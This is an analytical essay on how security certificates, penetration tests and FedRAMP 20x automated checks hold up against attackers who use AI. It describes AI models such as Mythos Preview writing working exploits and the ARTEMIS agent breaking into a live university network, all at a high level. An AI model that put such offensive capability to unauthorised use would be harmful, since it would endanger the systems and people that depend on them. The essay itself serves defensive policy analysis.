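# Can a security certificate issued on one date mean anything against adaptive attackers who use AI?

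## What a security certificate claims and how it goes out of date

A security certificate is a formal statement, from a body independent of the maker, that a product, service or organisation met written security requirements when evaluators examined it. European rules require one for the chips in passports and identity cards, the payments industry uses them for card terminals, and ordinary buyers rely on them because they have no laboratory of their own. Most are point-in-time certifications, which means nobody has to retest the defence until the next scheduled evaluation, which may be years away. The alternative is continuous assurance, in which somebody renews the evidence about a defence at short intervals or whenever something relevant changes.

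Outside security, certificates often lose little of their value over time. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a water pipe that must withstand a stated pressure. The pipe will face much the same pressure in the ground as in the laboratory. A chip or a login system, by contrast, has to withstand adaptive attackers, who study a particular defence and change their method until something works. They can read the published evaluation report and learn which parts of the product the evaluators did not examine. An AI-enabled attacker does the same work with AI, and so needs less time, skill or money.

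### Who does what

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified a family of Infineon smartcard chips on 10 July 2025 and published the report behind its decision (BSI, 2025).

The standard-setter writes the requirements, in this case the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Government agencies from twelve countries publish it with the standards bodies ISO and IEC. A testing laboratory then examines the product. TÜV Informationstechnik, which the BSI recognises for this work, finished evaluating Infineon's chips on 1 July 2025. The certifier, here the BSI, monitors the evaluation, checks that the laboratory applies the criteria as other laboratories do, and issues the certificate. The BSI also runs the German certification scheme, which sets the rules for this process. Elsewhere, a trade association or a regulator may own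 the scheme and leave the certifying to others.

Infineon applied for the evaluation and holds the certificate. It must tell the BSI immediately about any vulnerability that it or anyone else finds, and it must give customers the report and the user guidance. The buyers are the companies that put their own software on the chip and build it into a card and, indirectly, the banks and governments that issue the cards. The evaluation result holds only if buyers follow the guidance.

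*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) points out that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so it has reason to prefer one that asks fewer questions. The government certifier exists partly to counter this and can withdraw a laboratory's licence. In 2012 the three researchers knew of no case where that had happened, and laboratories with high standards had complained to them of losing business.

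### Testing, certification and assurance

People use the words "testing" and "certification" loosely. Testing produces information. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines it as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Certification is a decision and a public statement based on such information, and it must come from a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. When a manufacturer makes the same statement about its own goods, Carnahan and Phelps call it a supplier's declaration of conformity.

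The buyer wants assurance, which *CC:2022* (2022), the current edition of the Common Criteria standard, defines as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security requirements. Assurance comes in degrees, and it can shrink while the certificate stays the same, because the grounds for confidence include what people know about attacks, and that changes.

Murdoch and colleagues found a payment terminal that had been tested but not certified. Sellers of the Ingenico i3300, a shop terminal on which customers typed their card PINs, advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Yet a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. When the researchers asked for the certification report, they were refused. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government certifier had been involved.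 The UK banking body that ran the arrangement called such devices "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction few shopkeepers would have noticed.

### The exact claim

A security certificate claims only that the version tested, in the configuration tested, resisted the attacks tried, at the level of effort used, on the date of the test.

For the Infineon chips, the version is a list of fourteen hardware identifiers, three firmware releases and a set of optional software libraries with their version numbers. The configuration is whatever the evaluated documents permit, in the operating environment they describe. The attacks are those the evaluators considered, including snooping on the chip's memory and tampering with its sensors. As for effort, the BSI reports that no attack scenario with a "high" attack potential succeeded, provided that users apply every measure the developer requires.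 Attack potential is the Common Criteria score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. The date is July 2025.

The report also states that the evaluation did not cover one optional function or most of a toolbox of cryptographic routines, and did not rate the algorithms used for encryption and decryption. Customers can order the chip with a simpler form of authentication that gives no protection against impostors, but they must then provide that protection themselves.

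Nowhere in this is there a claim that the chip has no weaknesses. The Common Criteria have a term, residual vulnerability, for a weakness that only an attacker stronger than the expected one could exploit. A product can carry such a weakness and still pass. The BSI expressly gives no warranty, and European lawmakers were just as frank in *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), the law that set up the EU's certification framework: a recital calls for telling consumers that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee complete security. (The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) is a proposal to replace that law.)

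### Five ways the claim stops being useful

A certificate's claim about a past date can remain true and still not help someone relying on it now. This happens in five ways.

1. A latent flaw was missed. The weakness was in the product all along and the evaluators did not find it. Example: the researcher Thomas Roche showed in 2024 that Infineon's cryptographic software leaked information through its timing, a flaw that had been in certified chips for years.
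2. The product changed. Example: CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, from the Common Criteria users' forum, explains that a move from version 1.0 to 1.0.1 is enough to leave the new version without a certificate.
3. A new attack method appeared. Example: in the late 1990s cryptographers published a way to recover a chip's secret key from small variations in its power consumption, which earlier evaluators had no reason to test for.
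4. A known attack became cheaper. Example: finding a 56-bit key by trying every possibility took two days in 2001, and Murdoch and colleagues observed in 2012 that it would by then take far less.
5. The attack lies outside the scope. Example: the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant box for storing bank keys, held the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140, and attackers could extract its keys through software that the evaluation had not covered.

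Real cases often mix these. The attack on the IBM 4758 went through unevaluated software, but it also relied on cheap key search. The attacker first found two short keys by trial, then got the device to build a long key out of them. A holder can also lose the certificate by fixing a bug, because Common Criteria (2004), an early paper on keeping certificates current, counts a product as changed even when the only difference is a patch. Until the patched version has gone through a maintenance process, the buyer must choose between a certified version with a known bug and a patched version without a certificate.

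Outdated certificates matter most for products that stay in use for a long time. A passport is usually valid for ten years. Eurosmart (2022), the smartcard industry's trade association, calls the "security erosion" of the software in a passport's chip inevitable, because routine monitoring keeps finding new exploitable vulnerabilities in the software or the chip itself.

AI speeds up the search for flaws that evaluators missed, since a model can read code and try inputs for as long as someone pays for the computing. It can also come up with new attack methods, and it makes known attacks easier to carry out. Easier attacks matter because, in the Common Criteria's terms, a residual vulnerability is safe to leave in a product only while the attackers who could exploit it are rare. If AI gives ordinary attackers the skill they lacked, a weakness that the evaluators knew about and accepted becomes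 exploitable, even though the product hasn't changed.

AI will probably make certificates go out of date faster for systems that attackers can reach over a network than for devices they must physically obtain. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, a news report on the flaw that Roche found, the attack requires physical access, expensive equipment, customised software and technical talent. AI can write software and replace some of the talent, but an attacker still has to get hold of the device and pay for the equipment.

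Product changes and gaps in scope come from decisions by the certificate holder and the certifier, and AI affects them less directly. Developers who write code with AI can release new versions more often, and each version needs its own evaluation or maintenance. Attackers who use AI to do the work can probe everything around the evaluated part.

### How fast confidence could fall

Suppose successful attacks on a certified product arrive at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. If we divide the first *t* years after the certificate is issued into *n* short intervals, the chance of a successful attack in any one interval is about *rt/n*, so the chance of no successful attack in any of them is about (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ. As the intervals shrink, this approaches e^(−*rt*), the chance that no successful attack has arrived after *t* years.

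| Rate of successful attacks | No success after 1 year | No success after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per year, constant | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5 per year, constant | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1 in the first year, doubling every year | 90% | 5% |

The rates are invented. The figure of 61% appears twice because, at a constant rate, confidence depends only on the rate multiplied by time. Whatever the exact rate, if attackers become five times as productive, confidence falls as much in one year as it previously did in five. A scheme that accepted five-year certificates would then need one-year certificates to maintain the same level of confidence.

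A constant rate is unrealistic when attackers improve, because it implies that the product is no more likely to be broken in its fifth year than in its first. In practice, attackers publish techniques, reuse each other's tools, and tend to imitate successful attacks. In the last row of the table, the rate doubles every year, so the chance of no successful attack in five years is e^(−3.1), where 3.1 is the sum of the yearly rates (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.6). That is about 5%, compared with 61% at a constant rate of 0.1, although the first-year chance is 90% in both cases. A first year without a successful attack is therefore almost no evidence of whether the rate is constant or doubling. Rates can also fall, for instance when the maker repairs a flaw that attackers were close to finding. All these rates include successful attacks that nobody hears about.

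### Two views of a dated certificate

On one view, a dated certificate gives false comfort. In the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004), a panelist said of the C2 rating, which the US government used to award to computer systems under the Orange Book criteria, that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." Murdoch and colleagues describe how banks, when customers disputed card transactions, cited the certification of their systems as evidence that the customer must be at fault. The banks often withheld the certification reports, so neither the customer nor the court could see what the evaluators had left out. Eurosmart's industry paper *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) acknowledges that the European certificates for chip software show compliance at the time of certification and guarantee nothing later.

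A certificate can also be seen as setting a useful minimum and making attacks harder. The IBM 4758 is evidence for this view too. Layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected its keys from physical attack, and the successful attack went through the software instead. Evaluators missed the flaw in Infineon's chips, but exploiting it still took a laboratory and the victim's device. A buyer of a certified product knows at least that the easy attacks of the year it was certified did not work, which is more than anyone knows about most uncertified products.

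These views can be tested against cases because they imply different outcomes after a certificate is issued. If certificates mostly give false comfort, successful attacks should take much less effort than the evaluators tested for, and buyers should keep relying on the certificate long after the product is broken. If certification makes products harder to attack, successful attacks should take substantial effort or bypass the part that was evaluated. The outcome also depends heavily on what prompts a new evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues recommended that an advance in criminal capability should trigger one, alongside the usual expiry date. They noted that the card terminals they studied had likely been discontinued by the time their certificates expired.

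## Penetration tests repeated every year or every three years

A penetration test is an attack on an organisation's computer systems that the organisation itself orders. The testers look for weaknesses, try to use them to get in, and report what worked. Many companies know the practice from PCI DSS, the security rules that the big card brands impose, through a joint council, on anyone who handles card data. PCI SSC's *Information Supplement* (2008), an early guide from that council, distinguishes a penetration test from a vulnerability scan, which only lists weaknesses. A penetration tester also tries to exploit them, both from the internet and from inside the network, to find out whether an intruder could reach the data.

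Unlike an evaluated chip, which stays the same until its maker issues a new version, a company's network changes all the time. Staff add servers, edit firewall rules and install updates, so a penetration test report describes a network that has already changed a little by the time anyone reads it. The test's value depends a good deal on how soon the company has it repeated.

### What the report attests

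The official guidance to PCI DSS, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, says that a penetration test cannot be given a "pass" or a "fail", and that the best result is a list of weaknesses for the company to fix. The closest thing to a certificate comes later, when an assessor finds that the company complies with PCI DSS as a whole. To check the internal testing requirement, the assessor reads the scope and results of the latest test and interviews staff to verify that the tester was qualified and independent. The tester can be an employee, but in the 2008 guide's example, a firewall's administrator cannot test that firewall.

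PCI SSC also told companies to close any hole the testers used to get in and to repeat the test until it came back clean. A clean retest is good evidence that those holes are closed, but much weaker evidence about routes the testers never tried.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires a tougher exercise from institutions that supervisors select. *Threat Led Penetration Testing (TLPT)*, a guide from the Dutch central bank (DNB), describes the steps. The institution maps its critical functions. The central bank supplies a general picture of threats to the sector, and a specialist firm works out which hacker groups would plausibly attack the institution and what methods they use. Ethical hackers use this information to write several attack scenarios and carry them out on the institution's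 live systems. They may target employees as well as machines. Only a few people inside the institution know about the exercise, so security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion.

At the end, the central bank issues an attestation confirming that the test met the quality requirements. The attestation does not assess the bank's security, so a bank whose defences the testers easily breached can receive the same one as a bank that caught them on the first day, provided both ran the exercise properly and wrote up the lessons.

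### The intervals, and an alternative to the calendar

PCI DSS requires a penetration test at least every 12 months, and again after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications. Service providers, which handle card data for other companies, must also test the barriers between card systems and the rest of the network every six months. These tests were yearly until February 2018, according to PCI SSC's *How does PCI DSS Requirement 11.3.4.1 impact timing of penetration tests*. Article 26 of DORA requires threat-led tests at least every three years, though the supervisor may ask a particular institution to test more or less often.

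The PCI rule's retest trigger, the event that obliges a company to have its defence evaluated again, is a significant change in the company's own systems. If a company tests in January and somebody publishes a powerful new attack in February, the standard rule requires no new penetration test until the following January unless the company has made such a change.

Under PCI DSS's customized approach, a company may replace the prescribed steps with its own if it can show an assessor that they achieve the stated objective. For internal penetration tests, according to WithPCI, the objective is testing "as frequently as needed to address evolving and new attacks and threats". On paper, this is close to Murdoch and colleagues' proposal that an advance in criminal capability should trigger a new evaluation.

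The fixed schedule remains in use because it is easy to check. An assessor needs only two dates to see whether a company has tested within 12 months. To judge whether it has met the customized objective of testing "as frequently as needed", the assessor must form a view of how fast attacks are developing and how exposed the company is, then defend that view to a client who would rather pay for fewer tests. The customized objective is the right aim, but a company could use its flexibility to argue for a longer interval, whereas the 12-month rule guarantees a minimum frequency.

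### How long a new flaw waits

If a flaw is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, the average time from its appearance to the next test is half the interval between tests. That is three months for tests every six months, six months for yearly tests and eighteen months for tests every three years.

This assumes that the next test finds the flaw. If each test finds it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the flaw goes undetected for an average of *T*/2 before the first test and another (1 − *p*)/*p* intervals after it, or *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) in total. With yearly tests and an even chance of discovery, the average is eighteen months. With a one-in-four chance, it is three and a half years. Real tests are not independent, because a flaw that one team missed is probably hard for the next team to find too, and this makes the average time longer.

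Between penetration tests, companies install vendors' patches, and PCI DSS has long required quarterly vulnerability scans. These measures deal mainly with published flaws in commercial products. The penetration test matters more for weaknesses that no public catalogue lists, such as a default password, a mistake in an application the company wrote, or a chain of small errors that together let someone in.

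### How fast attackers exploit published flaws

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's security subsidiary Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell to minus seven days in 2025. Google counts from the release of the patch, so this means that attackers struck, on average, seven days before a patch was available. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

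The Zero Day Clock, a website that many well-known security professionals have endorsed, shows an even steeper fall. It measures the time from the day a flaw appears in the US government's vulnerability database to the first confirmed attack. Its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* lists a median of 771 days for flaws with 2018 identifiers (known as CVEs), half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, gets very different numbers from some of the same data. Its report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the median time from publication to known exploitation at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026.

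| Source | Counting starts at | How it groups the flaws | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Release of the patch | By year | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication in the US database | By the year in the flaw's identifier | Median of 0 days, mean of 21 days for 2025 |
| Garrity | Publication of the CVE | By the date when evidence of exploitation first appeared | Median of 80 days in the first half of 2026 |

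The grouping by year explains much of the difference between zero and 80 days. If a flaw is published in 2022 and attackers first use it in 2026, VulnCheck counts it in 2026, with a delay of about four years, while the Zero Day Clock counts it in 2022. The Zero Day Clock's row for 2025 can therefore contain only flaws that attackers have already used, which are necessarily ones they used soon after publication. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* lists this bias among its limitations. The last row, for 2026, is based on 44 flaws.

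The early years have the opposite problem. The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities began only in November 2021, and the Clock can use the date on which a flaw joined a list as the date of its exploitation. A flaw that criminals used within a week in 2018 may thus look as if it sat untouched for years. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, a blog post by someone who works on a competing vulnerability database, thinks the chart shows "more of a data skew than anything else". The post also compares counts: the Clock had 320 zero-days for 2024, where Jericho's own database had 89. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, though the Clock also includes anything exploited on the day of publication.)

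Google's mean can be negative when most exploited flaws are zero-days, even if attackers are slow to exploit the rest. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, an article on Mandiant's data for 2023, reports that 97 of 138 exploited flaws were zero-days. If attackers exploited 70% of flaws 20 days before the patch and the other 30% 20 days after it (the 20 days are invented), the mean would be minus eight days, yet a company could still have avoided nearly a third of the attacks by patching within two weeks. In the 2023 data, attackers were most likely to exploit the other flaws within a month of the patch, and had exploited nearly all of them within six months.

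All three sources leave out flaws with no known exploitation, which are the great majority. The Zero Day Clock counts about 1.5% of published CVEs. The figures therefore show how fast attackers exploit the flaws that interest them, but a company cannot use them to estimate how long it has before an average flaw becomes dangerous.

Even the longest of these times is shorter than the year between tests. When tests are a year apart, 78% of new flaws appear more than 80 days before the next one, and 93% do when tests are three years apart. No testing interval helps against a zero-day attack, which comes before any defender knows of the flaw. A company needs barriers inside its network and staff who notice intruders to defend against such attacks. A DORA test, unlike a scan, examines both.

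It is less clear whether attackers are still getting faster. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, found that 28.96% of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 had been attacked by the day they were published, up from 23.6% in 2024. Garrity later found that the share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, though the median time shortened to 80 days.

### Mythos Preview and the flaws that testers had missed

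In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had autonomously discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in decades-old code. The company limited access to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, for defensive work only. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, highlights a test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times in several hundred attempts, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two.

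These flaws were already present when penetration testers examined networks that ran the software. The testers did not report them because hardly anyone searches a browser or an operating system for unknown bugs during a week or two on site. Testers check whether the customer has installed the patches. A clean report from March 2026 was therefore no less accurate in May, but by then it was clearer how much the report left out.

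CERT-EU was already building its own AI penetration tester when the announcement came. Several agents, each responsible for one kind of vulnerability, work through the phases of a professional test, from reconnaissance to exploitation, and share what they find. They then write a patch for each confirmed flaw. The system consistently found exploitable vulnerabilities in production-grade applications. CERT-EU built it with publicly available models, so criminal groups and hostile states could build one too.

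Companies typically take 30 to 60 days to roll out patches because they have to test them first. CERT-EU wants critical flaws on exposed systems fixed within days, or temporary restrictions imposed at once where that is impossible. It also recommends testing security continuously and using AI to search one's own systems for flaws before attackers do.

According to the same article, an attacker needs only one working exploit and can ignore failed attempts, while a defender must check every reported flaw, including those the model reported by mistake, and fix the real ones without breaking anything else. In January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, ended their bug bounty programme, and in April the platform HackerOne suspended new submissions to a similar one. Both programmes had received more AI-generated reports, some genuine and some worthless, than their reviewers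 could handle.

By the middle of 2026, attackers do not appear to have made much use of vulnerabilities found with AI. Garrity matched 1,061 such vulnerabilities against VulnCheck's records and could confirm exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Of some 23,000 findings that Anthropic reported, 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had used one. The number of published flaws rose by 45% over the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, a similar number to 2024 and 2025. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped.

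That conclusion goes further than the data supports. Most of Anthropic's findings had no CVE yet, so a count of exploited CVEs could hardly include them, and defenders had the strongest model. Garrity also says that evidence of exploitation often surfaces well after a flaw is published. Still, the figures are good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that each flaw AI uncovers soon leads to a break-in. Kutscher similarly concluded that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures. A competent yearly test is quite good at finding such failures.

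### AI agents against professional testers

The best evidence on what AI can do against networks, as opposed to the software that runs on them, is an experiment at a large research university. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on the live network of the university's computer science department, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The professionals and the agents all started with a student's access rights. The researchers scored each valid finding for severity and technical difficulty.

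Their own agent, ARTEMIS, consists of a supervisor model that assigns tasks, any number of sub-agents that carry them out in parallel, and a module that checks findings before submission. They ran two versions. One used a mixture of models from several companies and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, with nine valid findings out of eleven submitted. The other used only GPT-5 and came seventh, with six valid findings out of eleven.

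The version of the agents that came second cost $59 an hour, roughly what the researchers give for a professional. The $18-an-hour version, which the study's abstract mentions close to the second-place result, came seventh. The agents mostly saved the effort of scheduling. A 16-hour run of the second-place version cost $944, so a company could repeat it every week for about $49,000 a year. The average time between a new flaw appearing and the next test would then be three and a half days, instead of six months with yearly tests. That price excludes the researcher who watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any time, and the university staff who monitored the network.

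The agents and the humans missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, but both versions of ARTEMIS missed it because they struggled with graphical interfaces. The humans gave up on an old server when modern browsers refused to open its login page because its encryption was so outdated. ARTEMIS broke into that server by working from the command line, where it set its tool to ignore the problem.

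The results for the human testers may matter more for the value of a yearly report. Together the ten testers found 49 different vulnerabilities, but none of them found more than 13. Most testers found the same two, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people. A customer who hired the most productive tester would therefore have learned of about a quarter of the vulnerabilities the group found, which is the basis for the three and a half years in the calculation above. A commercial test lasts one or two weeks and would find more than a tester can in ten hours. But every professional found at least one critical vulnerability in this network, even though its owners already ran monthly vulnerability checks and enforced strict patching.

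The experiment was easier for attackers than real life because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The sample was also too small for statistical tests. But the experiment understates the threat in one respect, because the agents ran on models from 2025. CERT-EU describes a benchmark of real critical vulnerabilities in web applications on which the best agents at first succeeded 13% of the time. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

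### How testers and regulators have responded

Testing firms have adopted AI quickly but limit its autonomy. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, summarises a survey by CREST, an industry body for security testers, of 26 firms that carry out threat-led tests. Of these, 81% use AI beyond the experimental stage, most commonly to write reports and gather information about the target. None of the eleven regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy lets AI carry out testing on its own.

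Requiring human approval during a simulated attack is sensible on a bank's live systems, where a clumsy scan can take down a service, but it affects what the test can show. Each pause for approval gives the bank's security team time that a real attacker using AI would not. A team that catches the testers after four hours has shown only that it can catch an attacker who works at that speed. CREST recommends that firms document such changes to the test conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions.

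Regulators reacted within weeks of the Mythos announcement, mostly by asking for faster repairs. In May 2026 the European Central Bank told banks to speed up their fixes. US bank regulators had set no formal expectations at that time, according to Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. In July the ECB ordered banks to close AI-related gaps in their cyber defences by 31 October, including the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). A directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described by Garrity, recommends patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

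British authorities have relied on guidance. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury asked firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. In November the financial regulators warned in non-binding practices that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

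None of these measures changes the 12-month testing interval in PCI DSS or the three-year interval in DORA. The clearest example of a shortened interval is the card industry's move to six-monthly segmentation tests in 2018, long before AI agents could do such work. Regulators may have their priorities right, since a test is of little use to a bank that takes two months to fix the flaws it finds. But patching fixes only published flaws, and the weak passwords and in-house errors that the testers found at the university would stay in place until the next test. The US government's programme for cloud services has gone furthest towards frequent testing, with automated checks every few days.

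### Do yearly certificates reduce losses?

A yearly check may do some good even if it is far too slow to keep up with attackers. The best evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme whose certificates last twelve months. An organisation declares that it has five basic controls (firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access control and protection against malware), and an assessor reviews the answers. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a hands-on technical check. The UK government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. In its 2024 impact evaluation, most of the certified organisations surveyed were confident that the controls protect them against common attacks.

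The survey result is weak evidence, because organisations that have paid for a certificate have some reason to think well of it. The insurance figure is better evidence, because a claim costs somebody money. But nobody assigned the certificates at random, and organisations that apply for one may already have been more careful, smaller, or less attractive to criminals. Those differences could explain the whole gap in claims only if certified organisations were about twelve times less likely to claim before they did anything to qualify. That is a lot, so I'd guess that the controls explain part of the gap, but we can't tell from the figure how much.

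Certification can also attract less trustworthy applicants. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, by the economist Benjamin Edelman, compared sites that carried the seal with sites that didn't, using a security firm's ratings of whether sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. By this measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

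Edelman's explanation is that a seal is worth most to sites that visitors have reason to distrust, while an honest, well-known shop gains little from one. If the issuer checks applicants carefully, the dubious sites fail and the seal is evidence that a site can be trusted. TRUSTe did little checking, so the sites with the most to gain from a seal got one.

Cyber Essentials probably suffers less from this, because applicants must put specific controls in place, and those controls stop common attacks whatever the applicant's motives. But the basic certificate still depends on the organisation's own answers, and a firm that wants it only to qualify for a government contract has a reason to overstate its controls. If many firms did this, holders of the Plus certificate should make noticeably fewer insurance claims than similar organisations with the basic one. Insurers could also sort claims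 by the age of the certificate. If protection fades between yearly checks, claims should be more frequent in the last months before renewal than in the first months after it.

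## FedRAMP 20x and automated checks every few days

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews the security of cloud services that US government agencies want to use. The programme began in 2011 and is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. FedRAMP certifies a service once, and each agency then decides whether to use it.

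FedRAMP calls its older route Rev5, after the fifth revision of the federal catalogue of security controls. The provider writes a long account of how it meets each control, and an independent assessor checks it. Some controls need an assessment every year and the rest only once every three years, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026). In a guide to its labels, FedRAMP describes Rev5 as a "point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork".

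In a review of its fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) reported that in late 2024 final authorisations were taking more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and that little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. Significant changes to a certified service also needed approval, which a software trade group complained in 2023 took another four to 12 months. A provider that wanted to rebuild part of its defences could therefore have to keep the certified version for most of a year.

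In March 2025 the GSA announced a replacement, FedRAMP 20x, in which software checks a service's defences every few days.

### What providers and assessors must do

Under 20x, a provider has to meet a set of key security indicators, which are short statements of what should be true of a secure service. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46, including that the provider logs and monitors changes to the service and that it encrypts or otherwise protects information. The provider decides how to meet each indicator, writes the decision down, and then keeps checking that the service still matches it. During the pilots, FedRAMP called this repeated checking persistent validation.

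The class of certificate determines how often the checks must run. The table combines the intervals and repair times in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) with the certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) released in June.

| Class | Former level | Automated checks at least | Automated methods per indicator | Recommended time to reduce the most urgent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
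| A | Ready (entry level) | Monthly (recommended) | Optional | 4 days |
| B | Low | Every 7 days | 1 (recommended) | 4 days |
| C | Moderate | Every 3 days | 2 | 2 days |
| D | High | No interval yet | 4 | 12 hours |

The class letters show how much information the provider supplies, so a Class C service is not necessarily more secure than a Class B one. Things that software can't check, such as staff training or the procedure for handling a break-in, must be checked every three months.

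The checks in Classes B and C are compulsory, but the repair times are recommendations, and they are counted from when the provider finishes evaluating the flaw. The three-day rule covers only whether machines and settings are in the state the provider intended, and the provider may check a sample. FedRAMP only recommends a wider search for vulnerabilities in everything likely to change, every 14 days for Class C.

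A failed check counts as a vulnerability, which the provider must track and deal with like any other. A failure of the checking process also counts, as does a written statement that no longer matches the service. This is a good rule because a crashed script that reports nothing looks much like a service with nothing wrong.

The independent assessor still comes once a year and must cover every indicator. Under the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, assessors had to examine the provider's checking process, including whether it covered everything it should. They could not rely on screenshots, configuration dumps or other static output, except to test whether the process that produced them was accurate. A screenshot shows a setting only at a moment the provider chooses. The June 2026 rules replaced this ban with a softer note that assessors should look at the actual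 measures, including the code where appropriate, and not "simply review documentation or screenshots".

### One indicator from rule to report

The Restricting Network Traffic indicator requires providers to keep reviewing whether their machines are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". Suppose a Class C company keeps agency records in a database and decides that only its own application servers may connect to it. The company writes this down as its goal and specifies that the check fails if any other machine can open a connection.

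The company needs two automated methods. One script could compare the live firewall settings with the approved version, and another could try to connect from a machine that the firewall should block. FedRAMP itself uses a firewall to illustrate the difference between verification and validation. Providers verify that the rule is in place, then validate that it stops traffic, and they must give assessors evidence of both. A rule can look correct and still have no effect, for instance if an earlier rule has already let the traffic through.

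On Monday an engineer opens the database to the internet to fix a problem and forgets to close it. Both scripts fail by Thursday at the latest. The company records a vulnerability and makes its own estimates of how much harm it could do to agencies, whether attackers can reach it from the internet, and whether they are likely to exploit it. If all three estimates are as bad as possible, the company should fix the vulnerability or reduce the danger within two days. If the potential harm is in the middle of the scale, it has 16 days.

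The failure then becomes part of the indicator's history. A Class C provider must supply at least six months of such results, although a new applicant without that much history can promise to collect it. The results go into the certification package. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) encourage agencies to monitor this kind of current information automatically. At the next yearly assessment, the assessor should look at the two scripts as well as their results.

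### What frequent checks renew

When checks run every three days, a change like this goes undetected for a day and a half on average, compared with six months for a yearly penetration test.

These averages hold only if the check tests for the flaw. A new team of human testers has some chance of finding what the last team missed. A script does the same thing every time, so its chance of finding any particular flaw is close to either one or zero. If it is zero, running the script about 120 times a year won't find the flaw.

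The checks therefore help with some of the five ways in which a certificate goes out of date much more than with others.

| What happened | How much the automated checks help |
|---|---|
| A latent flaw was missed | Little, until somebody publishes the flaw and scanners can recognise it |
| The product changed | A great deal, if the change breaks one of the provider's stated goals |
| A new attack method appeared | Not at all, until somebody writes a check for it |
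| A known attack became cheaper | Somewhat, if the provider repairs flaws faster as a result |
| The attack lies outside the scope | Hardly at all |

FedRAMP has tried to deal with easier attacks through its rules on evaluating flaws. In notices to providers, FedRAMP (2026) said they must now assume attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. That is a sensible default when AI can write the exploit. The rule makes providers treat more flaws as urgent but doesn't help them find flaws.

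The certificate's limited scope is a particular problem for AI companies, which hold several of the early certificates. None of the 46 indicators covers whether a user can persuade a model to give dangerous help, a risk that needs its own signals. An agency that buys a certified chatbot has evidence about the accounts, networks and data storage around the model, but very little about the model itself.

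### Checking a configuration and attacking a system

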